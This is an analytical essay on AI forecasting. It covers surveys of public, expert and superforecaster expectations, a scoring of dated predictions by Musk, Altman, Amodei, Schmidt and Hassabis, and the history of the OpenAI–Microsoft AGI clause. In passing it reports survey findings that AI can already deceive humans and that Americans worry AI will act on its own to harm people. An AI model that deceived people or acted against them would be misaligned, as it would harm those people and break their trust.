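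The group may be unusual. In spring 2026, 42% of its members expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February, found that only 16% expected a positive effect on society over the same period. Pew offered the answer "equally positive and negative", which 31% chose, but even if half of them had chosen "positive" instead, the figure would have been about 32%.

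In the panel's first three rounds, the public forecast less progress than the experts in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%. The median expert thought that generative AI would assist 18% of American work hours in 2030, while the public said 10%. Some 23% of the experts and 6% of the public thought that AI would have nearly solved FrontierMath, the advanced mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2030.

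The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) summarises the eighth round, which took place in April and May 2026 and covered longer-range milestones. One question used the evaluator METR's time horizon, which measures the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Panelists forecast when AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of eight hours or more. The median date was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

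The public's forecasts imply a sudden slowdown. The longest time horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the public's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3 hours, a doubling in about eight months. Going from 3 hours to 8 takes less than one and a half further doublings, so reaching 8 hours in 2037, the public's date, would mean more than seven years per doubling. The experts' figures imply about three years per doubling, and the superforecasters' a little over one. The medians come from separate questions, so possibly no one held both views. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which already exceeded the public's forecast for the end of 2026.

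The same round asked about AGI, which the institute defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition is looser on cost than the 2023 survey of researchers, which required machines to be cheaper than people, and it leaves out physical work. A footnote to the same summary describes AGI as beating "the top human performance" on most non-physical tasks, which is much harder than beating the 90th percentile.

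Panelists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they expected this if it happened. The median expert gave an 80% chance and the year 2050, and superforecasters gave 80% and 2047. The institute's headline gives a median forecast of AGI by 2050, but that leaves out the 20% chance that it will not come this century. The median expert's figures imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (50% of 80%). The experts' forecast for when AGI would come, if it came this century, reached 75% by 2065, so the overall chance would pass 50% in about 2057.

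The summary does not include a date by which the public expects AGI. The software question comes closest to a direct comparison, but it concerns a much narrower ability.

### Disputes over the panel's wording

One of the panel's first questions described "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" AI progress by the end of 2030. A critic objected that the slow scenario was already ambitious. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an expert eight hours, and robots loaded the dishwasher in some homes, so respondents who expected less progress had no scenario to choose.

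A member of the institute's team replied that panelists were meant to pick the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. This answers the complaint that sceptics had no option, but putting such a scenario at the bottom of the scale may still have suggested to them what a reasonable forecast was. The scenario has turned out too modest in one respect. It described AI in 2030 as rarely finding new solutions to difficult problems, but an AI model produced the Navier–Stokes proof in 2026.

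Another objection led the institute to correct its report. It had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in December 2030, then reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. But a forecaster who is certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" and 70% will choose "moderate" would answer 30%, even though she has no doubt about what will happen. In December 2025 the institute changed its report to say that the average expert thought 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario.

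The error affects neither the AGI question, which asks for the probability of a definite event (a majority of the panel agreeing), nor the software question, which depends on METR's measurements.

The critic also pointed to an earlier survey by the institute, on the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" beside examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. The team member replied that this problem is specific to very small probabilities. That is probably right, and estimates of when human-level AI will arrive should depend less on the answer format, but the example shows that some people's first answers may have little basis.

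### A survey with detailed definitions

The Swedish result seems to conflict with Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In it, 75% thought that someone would develop "Expert-level AI", and only 15% expected something to prevent it. For "Superhuman AI", the figures were 67% and 23%.

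Bryson Gillette first showed people descriptions of expert-level and superhuman AI. Expert-level AI meant autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts "across a wide range of tasks", such as diagnosing illness, running a company's strategy and writing critical software. Superhuman AI would far exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. The descriptions also named companies working on these systems. People then chose among scenarios in which developers build the technology, for instance with minimal safeguards, and scenarios in which something prevents it.

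People who have just read that Google and OpenAI are building something are less likely to say it will never exist. "A wide range of tasks" is also a much easier standard to meet than "all types of jobs". These differences could explain the entire gap between 28% of Swedes and 75% of Americans, so the gap is not evidence that Americans expect more from AI.

The definitions seem to have helped people give coherent answers. In 2023, Americans asked about undefined terms put human-level AI and superintelligence equally far away, but Bryson Gillette's respondents put superhuman AI much later than expert-level AI. They did so despite being told in the description that many researchers thought the step from one to the other could take months or weeks.

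Bryson Gillette also scored people on 16 questions about what AI could do at the time. Of the highest scorers, 86% expected expert-level AI, compared with 59% of the lowest. People who knew less about AI thus tended to expect less of it, whereas the 2018 survey had given some reason to suspect that ignorance made people expect too much. Many people also underrated existing AI, and fewer than half knew that it could already deceive humans.

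### Whether progress has surprised people

If the public had been expecting too much of AI, many people should be disappointed by now. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) surveyed 1,397 American adults by telephone. Of these, 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast and 8% not as fast. Women were more likely than men to say "faster" (56% to 45%), and differences between most age groups were small.

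This is hard to reconcile with the earlier surveys. In 2023 the median American guess was that AGI would arrive in mid-2025, but by March 2026 few people thought it had. Some may have forgotten what they once expected, which the poll could not detect because it recorded how surprised people felt without checking their earlier forecasts. It seems more likely that most people never expected AGI by a particular date. Someone who tells a pollster "two years" for a term she has just heard will not be waiting for it to arrive then.

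YouGov (2026) polled 1,549 adult citizens for *The Economist* from 9 to 11 May, and 71% said AI was moving too fast. The poll is easy to confuse with Quinnipiac's, but it asked how people felt about the pace of AI, and someone who had predicted that pace exactly could still think it too fast.

The answers to even this simple question depend on its format. Three weeks later, YouGov (2026) reported that 65% thought AI was advancing too quickly, but about 12% had given no view. The earlier poll, which found 71%, had offered only three answers, and its figures add up to 100%. Excluding the undecided raises the later figure to 74%, so the apparent fall from 71% to 65% is no evidence that people had grown calmer. Pew's February figure of 63%, with 16% not sure, becomes 75% in the same way.

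The polls of autumn 2026 focus on people's worries about AI and on what governments should do. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC. In the survey, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

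Concern about very powerful AI is weak evidence that people expect it, because a person can worry about a 2% risk. In the September edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". But when YouGov offered the statement that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds a superintelligence, only 22% agreed and half disagreed. The Quinnipiac figure also doesn't show when people expect such systems.

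### What people think AI can do now

Expectations also depend on where people think AI stands today. In YouGov's poll at the end of May, 43% said that AI's thinking and reasoning were worse than humans', 21% about the same and 17% better. When YouGov asked 1,110 adult citizens in July to compare AI's thinking with the average person's, 29% said it was worse, 25% the same and 33% better.

The share saying "better" nearly doubled in seven weeks, but the July question also used an easier comparison. The word "humans" can make people think of the best thinkers as well as the typical person.

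The rest of the July poll suggests that people were not comparing levels of ability very carefully. The share saying AI thinks better than the average person exceeded the share saying it thinks worse by 4 percentage points. The same margin was 1 point for the average college professor, 13 for Democrats and 15 for Republicans, even though Democrats and Republicans make up much of the public. Members of each party rated the other party's thinking poorly, so some of these answers reflected dislike. The ratings by type of question were more sensible, with 44% saying AI was better than people at factual questions and only 25% saying so for questions that need creativity.

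YouGov has also asked twice a year since January 2021 whether robots will become more intelligent than humans. According to Our World in Data's *Robot intelligence survey* (2026), people can answer that most robots have already developed higher intelligence than humans, that robots will be able to in the future, or that they never will. They can also choose "none of these" or "don't know". The unchanged wording makes the series useful for following opinion over time. But "in the future" could mean next year or the year 2500, and none of the statements fits someone well who thinks that one chatbot has overtaken people but most robots have not.

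### Differences that method alone could explain

No two of the main surveys of expectations had the same target and the same form of answer.

| Survey | Who answered | What had to arrive | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe, 2018 | 2,000 American adults | Machines better than the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks | A chance for each of three years |
| Pauketat and colleagues, 2023 | 1,099 American adults | "Human-level AI", undefined | A number of years, or never |
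| Fors Connolly and colleagues, 2024 | 1,026 Swedish adults | Machines that do all types of jobs as well as humans | Will or will not, then a period |
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | 2,000 American adults | AI as good as skilled experts across a wide range of tasks | Ways of developing or preventing it, and a period |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | An engaged American panel, reweighted | AI that does eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | The year with even odds |

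The apparent shift in public opinion, from expecting human-level AI by 2026 to mostly answering "never", could therefore be due to differences between the surveys. The Swedish respondents lived in a different country, were asked about a harder target and could not give a probability.

The reversal between the public and the experts is harder to explain away, because on LEAP both groups answered the same questions at the same time. In Walsh's 2017 survey, experts and non-experts also answered the same questions at the same time, but the non-experts gave the earlier dates. The kind of question may explain the difference. Many LEAP questions concern a quantity with a known present value, such as a time horizon of 1.5 hours, and a cautious person can answer with a slightly higher number. A question about when machines will match people provides no starting point, and "fairly soon" is an easy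 answer. The same person could give both answers and look overoptimistic in one survey and too conservative in the other. Asking one sample both LEAP's questions and the 2018 question would test this.

Experience might also have made people more cautious, because people who use chatbots every day see their mistakes. Pew found that 49% of American adults used chatbots in 2026, compared with 33% in 2024, when its question was slightly different. But YouGov found in July that people who use AI a lot were more likely than others to say that it beats humans at every type of reasoning in the poll, which counts against this explanation.

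Questions repeated in the same form are better evidence of real change. Quinnipiac asked in April 2025 and again in March 2026 how advances in AI would affect the number of job opportunities, and the share expecting a decrease rose from 56% to 70%.

LEAP repeated a question about AI's impact by 2040, rated on a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026 the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. Americans seem to have become much surer that AI will eliminate jobs while barely raising their estimate of its overall impact.

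## Dated predictions by AI company leaders, 2023 to 2026

The heads of AI companies have been more willing than most people to put a year, or even a number of months, on their predictions, and some of their deadlines have now passed. The best-known of these forecasts show how late the predicted events were and how much the verdict on each forecast depends on its exact wording, but, like the lists of failed predictions, they cannot show how often the forecasters are wrong.

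### Two forecasts for 2025

In 2024 Elon Musk, head of Tesla and the AI company xAI, predicted AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of such forecasts, quoted the remark in Fortune (2025). According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, Musk also said in late 2024 that AI would "100%" exceed the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030.

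The first claim was hedged with "probably", but it still clearly failed. As late as spring 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured at an 80% success rate was only about three hours. GPT-6 Astra has since come much closer in mathematics, but not in practical office work. AI Forecast Ledger marks Musk's forecast as missed.

In 2022 Musk said he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. Marcus offered to bet against him and others raised the pool to $500,000, but Musk had not replied when Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) described the offer. In 2024 he moved the date up to 2025. After that year ended, he told the World Economic Forum at Davos that AI smarter than any human might come by the end of 2026, which is now less than four weeks away, and would come no later than 2027.

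Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hedged more. In his January 2025 essay *Reflections*, he wrote that 2025 might bring the first AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision) to "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies". A single agent at one firm would satisfy the first half of this prediction. The second half is easier to test, at least in software, where programmers share code on GitHub and propose changes to projects through pull requests. According to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026), agents opened 17% of the site's pull requests in March 2026 and over 40% in September, when they opened 110 million.

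*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses 300 million work records from 718 firms, including code changes and calendar entries, to compare firms that had just adopted AI tools with firms that had not yet done so. Agents raised coding productivity, but software output rose by less. Code took longer to review, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers commented more. The Ledger counts Altman's forecast as a miss, which is fair for 2025. In software it came true some time in 2026, if the increase in output is large enough to count as "materially" changing it.

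### Ninety per cent of the code

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the most disputed of these forecasts at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 (transcript: CFR, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", which meant between June and September 2025. He said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code", but that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and judge whether a design was secure. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that people often misreport his forecast, for instance by turning the "may" into a firm prediction.

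Amodei did not say whose code he meant. The plain reading of "the code" is code written by programmers everywhere, and on that reading he was far off. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) puts the AI-generated share of Google's new code at 50% in the autumn of 2025. The article also reports a survey by the software company Sonar, in which 1,149 respondents put the AI share of their own code at 42% for 2025, including code that AI had only helped with.

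Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considered the most generous reading of the forecast, that Amodei meant Anthropic's own code. In October 2025, a little over seven months after the forecast, Amodei told Marc Benioff of Salesforce that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff pressed him, he said this held "on many teams" but "not uniformly". Redwood estimated, partly from private conversations with Anthropic employees, that AI wrote about 90% of the code on a minority of teams and nearer 50% across the company.

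That estimate covers merged code, meaning lines that become part of a shared program. Programmers also write scripts that they run once and throw away. If an engineer merges 1,000 lines in a week, 500 of them written by AI, and has AI write another 4,000 lines of throwaway scripts, AI has written 50% of the merged lines and 90% of all the lines. Redwood thought that AI's share of all useful code at Anthropic would be closer to 90% than to 50%, but that few listeners would have understood Amodei that way.

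Redwood took the middle of "three to six months" as the date by which Amodei gave his forecast an even chance of coming true. That implies he saw about a 65% chance of it coming true within six months and a 35% chance of it taking longer. Someone who had given 70% to its taking longer would have put twice as much probability on what happened, an advantage forecasters call one bit. Redwood's writer guessed that he would have gained a little over one bit on Amodei, a modest margin. He was more troubled that Amodei had called the forecast true without clearly correcting himself.

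Later figures show the share rising. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports the figure from JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools.

| Whose code | When | AI's share | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2025 | About 50% | Merged lines, by Redwood's estimate |
| Google | April 2026 | 75% | New code, which engineers then approve |
| Developers in the JetBrains survey | 2026 | 47% | New code |
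| GitHub's users | September 2026 | Over 40% | Pull requests that agents started |

Nobody has measured the share of code that AI writes across the whole industry. The GitHub figure probably understates it, because a person can open a pull request in which a chatbot wrote every line. Even so, these figures would have to be badly wrong for the true share to be 90%. If Amodei meant everyone's code, his prediction had not come true by September 2025 and still has not in December 2026.

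If he meant Anthropic's code, his forecast did not come true on time. Redwood expected the company to reach 90% nine to 15 months after the forecast, between December 2025 and June 2026. In February 2026, in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei told the podcaster Patel that the 90% had happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic. He had said much the same in October, when it was probably false, so his word is weak evidence. But Google's share rose from 50% to 75% in about half a year, and a similar rise at Anthropic would have taken it most of the way to 90%.

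In the same interview Amodei called the 90% "a very weak criterion" and complained that people had taken him to mean companies would need 90% fewer engineers. He listed harder criteria in order, starting with AI writing 100% of the lines, then doing 90% of an engineer's whole job (including testing, setting up machines and writing memos), then all of it, and only much later reducing demand for engineers by 90%. Patel made the same point by observing that compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, in a sense already write 100% of the lines. Redwood guessed that even if AI really did write 90% of the code, an engineer's productivity would less than double, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

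Amodei's complaint was justified, since he had said in March 2025 that programmers would remain and become more productive. But someone who heard that AI would soon write 90% of all code could hardly have guessed that this was the easiest of several milestones.

### Eric Schmidt on programmers and mathematicians

Eric Schmidt, who ran Google until 2011, made two forecasts in 2025 with the same one-year deadline. In April he told a conference in Washington that AI would replace most programmers within a year and reach superintelligence within six years, according to SAN's *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year*. By July he had softened the first part, saying in a podcast interview transcribed by Singju Post (2025) that programmers "don't go away", though he expected junior ones to, and eventually senior ones too. In April 2026 most programmers still had their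 jobs.

Munis (2026), in *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*, reported in February that the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, thought the job title "software engineer" could disappear by the end of the year. As of December 2026, companies still employ people with that title.

Schmidt's other forecast came in the July interview. He thought it "likely, in my opinion" that people would see "world class mathematicians emerge in the next one year that are AI based". World-class AI programmers would follow within one or two years. His reasoning was that mathematics and programming use small, exact languages compared with ordinary speech, and that a system can practise them without data from the outside world, so that progress depends mainly on electricity. Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped.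 Almost everyone underestimated it*. (Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, had not expected it either.)

The deadline was the middle of July 2026. On 10 July GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a publicly released OpenAI model, proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which was about fifty years old. The conjecture is that any network in which no single link holds two parts together has a collection of loops that together run along every link exactly twice. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, the prompt told the model to spend at least eight hours before giving up, and it produced a proof in one. On 19 July Levant Alpöge of Anthropic announced that the company's Fable model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem from 1939. Others had verified it before the mathematician Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning, according to *Mathematicians grapple with a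 ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026).

The Navier–Stokes proof followed in September. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, it was only the second solution of a Millennium Prize problem. Rumours circulated about the proof's origins, and OpenAI denied all the allegations. The July results do not depend on the proof. In October OpenAI released work on 372 more problems.

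Whether this makes AI a world-class mathematician depends on what the job includes, since people still chose most of the problems and somebody has to understand the answers. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, though he had no doubt that some of the ideas would prove useful once people had absorbed them. But if Schmidt's prediction required only that AI solve hard open problems, he was right almost to the week.

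He was wrong about programmers and right about mathematicians partly because his forecast about mathematicians depended only on what AI could do. To replace most programmers, companies would also have had to reorganise their work, and Chen and Stratton's firms were still struggling to review what AI wrote.

### GPT-5 and the forecasts still open

In January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. Altman said that talking to it was like talking to a PhD-level expert on any topic, but told reporters that it still lacked something "quite important" for AGI, such as the ability to keep learning after release. The next day he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term".

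GPT-5 disappointed many people. An August article in Fortune (2025) listed the disappointment among the warning signs of an AI bubble, alongside the enormous spending on data centres. It also pointed to an essay Schmidt co-wrote for the *New York Times* on 19 August, in which he conceded that the timing of AGI was uncertain. Many took GPT-5 as a sign that progress was stalling, but that forecast turned out to be worse than Schmidt's. Eleven months later, a public model in the GPT-5 series proved the fifty-year-old conjecture.

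In January 2025 Altman told Bloomberg that AGI would "probably get developed" during President Trump's term, so his prediction remains open until January 2029. A weakness of the prediction is that OpenAI has a large say in whether it comes true. When Astra launched in September 2026, Greg Brockman, the company's president, said "welcome to the AGI era" but also that "everyone has a different definition of AGI", according to AkitaOnRails' *You're an Idiot if You Believe the Misleading Ads* (2026), a critic's blog post. On Brockman's view the prediction has already come true, but Astra's low scores on practical tasks suggest that it has not under the definition in OpenAI's charter.

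Amodei's broadest forecast has a year left. At Davos in January 2025 he said that "by 2026 or 2027" AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". Gizmodo quoted this without a hedge. In March he gave the Council on Foreign Relations a more careful version, saying he expected models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields, able to do any job that a person can do remotely, in two, three or "maybe four" years. He put his confidence at "maybe 70 or 80 percent" and said that if progress stopped, people might spend the next ten years laughing at him. The March forecast was much narrower, since remote work excludes plumbing and nursing, and "maybe four" years moved the end of the range from 2027 to March 2029.

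In February 2026 Dario Amodei told Patel there was a 90% chance of what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and said that AI would handle software engineering from end to end in one or two years. Anthropic was not buying computing power on the assumption that such a system would arrive the next year because, he explained, even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company (Fortune, 2026). He was more confident about the technical milestone than about how quickly firms would adopt the results. He described change inside a large company as "fiddly", with lawyers to consult and security permissions to rewrite.

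The Davos forecast will almost certainly turn out wrong at the end of 2027 if it covers physical work. It could still come true for work done at a computer, but an AI system would have to improve at office tasks as fast as Astra's predecessors did at mathematics.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind used to be more cautious than the other leaders. In 2025 he put AGI five to ten years away, between 2030 and 2035, a prediction AI Forecast Ledger lists as pending. Kanchwala reported that in October 2026 he said two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029. He moved his date earlier while most of the others were pushing theirs back or making weaker claims. One of the hosts who interviewed Schmidt in 2025 remarked that Hassabis "keeps redefining" AGI, most recently as a system that could discover relativity from the data Einstein had. Since he has made the target harder and still expects to reach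 it sooner, he has presumably changed his mind about the technology, and the mathematics results are an obvious reason.

### How late is late?

Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts in October 2026 and concluded that company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, while almost everyone else, including AI researchers, expected too little progress. He wrote that someone would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months, or one to three times as long. Schmidt had offered a similar correction in the July 2025 interview, saying that the dates popular in San Francisco were probably off by a factor of one and a half or two.

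The forecasts whose deadlines have passed allow a rough check.

| Forecast | Promised wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|
| Musk: AI smarter than any one human | About 12 months | About 24 months so far |
| Altman: agents change companies' output | 12 months | About 20 months, in software only |
| Amodei: 90% of everyone's code | 3 to 6 months | 21 months so far |
| Amodei: 90% of Anthropic's code | 3 to 6 months | 9 to 15 months, by Redwood's estimate |
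| Schmidt: most programmers replaced | 12 months | 20 months so far |
| Schmidt: world-class AI mathematicians | 12 months | 12 to 14 months |

The entry for Altman lists his forecast as coming true in September 2026, when agents were starting over 40% of pull requests, but someone else could reasonably choose another month.

Three of the six forecasts, those about mathematics and about software in places that adopted AI early, fit Todd's rule. Amodei's forecast about everyone's code does not, because three times the longest period he gave ended in September 2026. The rule allows until late 2027 for Musk's forecast and until April 2028 for Schmidt's about programmers. Todd may yet be right about those two, but nobody can say now that they were only a little too optimistic.

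The rule is also less reassuring for longer promises, because the possible delay grows with the promised time. A six-month promise that takes 18 months is a year late. Amodei's Davos forecast gave itself about three years, so the rule would put its outcome anywhere from the end of 2027 to the end of 2033, and Altman's AGI could arrive as late as 2037. Todd derived the rule from short waits and did not claim that it holds for long ones. The one detailed scenario that has been scored in a similar way fits the rule well enough so far. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later raised that estimate to about 75%.

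### Marcus's case

Marcus thinks the missed dates are a symptom of a more serious problem. He argued in *Fortune* in February 2025 that the companies had built almost everything on the belief that bigger models trained with more computing power would become generally intelligent. He quoted Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, who had written in 2022 that "The Game is Over!" and that only scale remained. Musk's forecast for 2025 seemed to Marcus to follow from the same belief. If that belief is wrong, the companies have no basis for predicting when AGI will arrive.

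Marcus wrote in *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame* that science of Nobel quality needs sound logic, reliable causal reasoning and originality, and that AI did not have a firm grasp of any of them. He noted that AI could not reliably solve river-crossing puzzles, and that people still chose the research goals even with Google's best system for scientists. The essay also covers Hinton on radiologists and Musk on robotaxis.

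The mathematics of 2026 refutes part of this. A computer-checked proof is logically sound by definition, and a counterexample that people failed to find for 87 years is original by most standards. Marcus changed his objection when the October results appeared. He wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) that the system behind them might be a real step towards AGI, or might only be a clever combination of Lean and artificial training data, in which case it would work only where a computer can check the answers. (Lean is a language in which a computer can check a proof.) OpenAI had disclosed too little about its method for anyone to tell.

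In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) calls this kind of retreat a shell game in which sceptics say "wake me up when" AI does some particular thing, and when it does, say that nobody ever doubted it and name another. He recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have accepted AI solving a Millennium Prize problem as the time to panic. The complaint partly applies to Marcus, who called Schmidt's forecast a fantasy. But a sceptic's new objection could still be right, even if he has changed the test.

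On the scored list, the forecasts that came true, or came true late, were about mathematics and code, where a machine can check an answer and the system can practise against the checker. The forecasts about general intelligence or replacing people have failed or are still open. Amodei made the same distinction when he spoke to Patel. His remaining doubt was about tasks that nobody can easily verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental discovery like CRISPR or writing a novel.

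Amodei and Marcus disagree about whether skill at tasks that can be verified will carry over to tasks that cannot. Amodei said that he already saw substantial generalisation of this kind. He also denied that newer training methods, which reward a model for correct answers, abandon scaling. He said that his 2017 hypothesis had always included such methods and that performance still rose steadily with more training. Marcus can reply that this makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since almost any success achieved with a lot of computing power would count in its favour.

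## The OpenAI–Microsoft contract and pressure from investors

Company leaders who predict when AGI will arrive also have to raise enormous sums of money, and people who doubt their dates often suspect that fundraising is the reason for those dates. From 2019 to 2026, part of what Microsoft had paid for in its agreement with OpenAI depended on whether AGI existed, and the two companies repeatedly changed the rules for deciding whether it did.

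### What Microsoft stood to lose

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). At the start, OpenAI said it needed a lot of capital for computing power and would cover the cost by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Willison (2026) traces the wording of the AGI clause from there in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

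VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's six-member nonprofit board would decide when the company had achieved AGI, and that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover such a system. Microsoft would have kept the older models, but its customers would presumably have wanted the new system, which would be able to do most people's jobs.

The 36-page contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes its definition of AGI, which is almost word for word the one in OpenAI's charter and is no easier to measure in a contract. If OpenAI's board had wanted to get rid of Microsoft, it could have announced that a strong model met the definition, and Microsoft could have replied that "most" economically valuable work includes a great deal that no model can do.

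A belief that AGI was close probably did not persuade Microsoft to invest in 2019. An investor who expected AGI within a few years would be unlikely to have accepted rights that ended when it arrived, at least not at the same price. Microsoft probably thought either that AGI was remote or that OpenAI's board would never declare it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified at the trial that the return could just as easily have been zero, according to GeekWire.

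### AGI as a level of profit

In December 2024 The Information reported a different definition, found in documents that OpenAI gave to investors. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the older definition, so a system would have had to both outperform people and bring in the money.

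Profit is an odd measure of intelligence, because a program that was extremely good at placing advertisements might earn $100 billion without being able to do most jobs. If three companies built human-level AI in the same year, competition might push their prices so low that none of them would qualify. The reported wording also required only the ability to generate the profits, so someone would still have had to forecast them, and the companies could have argued about that forecast just as they could have argued about "most" work.

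The threshold makes more sense as protection for Microsoft. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so its board could not easily have declared AGI before then. A commercial definition like this doesn't show what OpenAI's researchers thought AGI was, though people often quote it as if it did.

### The expert panel and the end of the clause

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI, so OpenAI no longer had the final decision (Microsoft, 2025). The announcement did not name the panel's members or the test they would apply. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI.

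A verified declaration of AGI would still have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. Microsoft would also have lost its exclusive right to host the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise have lasted until 2030. But Microsoft now held about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, or ten times what it had invested, so it would have profited as an owner from many of the same changes that hurt it as a customer.

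The arrangement lasted six months. In April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced that the payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap that The Information put at $38 billion. Willison took the phrase to mean that the AGI clause was dead, and The Verge agreed that it was. As recently as February the two companies had said that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for recognising it had not changed.

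| | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI exists | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, if an expert panel agrees | Nobody needs to |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models | Pre-AGI models only | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | On pre-AGI technology only | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |

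While the clause was in force, OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI, because a declaration would have freed it from obligations to Microsoft, but it never made one. Greg Brockman said in September 2026 that he personally thought AGI had arrived, when no payment depended on the claim and no panel would check it. Astra may have been the first model he thought good enough. Still, if OpenAI's leaders had been willing to call any strong model AGI for money, they passed up several years of chances to do so.

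### The argument that AGI is a fundraising message

In *AI Generated Business*, a December 2024 report for the AI Now Institute, the technology journalist Brian Merchant argued that the promise of AGI had drawn capital and attention to OpenAI while it was still looking for a way to make money. The institute is a research organisation critical of the industry, but the argument is plausible. A big enough future reward can justify almost any loss today, and investors can't easily tell that AGI is late when nobody agrees on what it is. Some of the best evidence came from Altman, who told an audience in 2019 that OpenAI had no idea how it would earn revenue, and that once it had built a generally intelligent system it would ask the system how to produce a return for investors.

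OpenAI says the cause runs the other way, and that it raises money because AGI requires expensive computers. Dario Amodei wrote in an October 2024 essay that he had mostly avoided talking about AI's benefits, partly because companies that do so can sound like propagandists, though the rest of the essay describes those benefits. Nadella told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025 that a company claiming an AGI milestone for itself was "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and that the real test would be the world economy growing at 10% a year. Altman had also become less attached to the term "AGI". Field (2025) reported in *OpenAI has an AGI problem* that Altman preferred to set a dated goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

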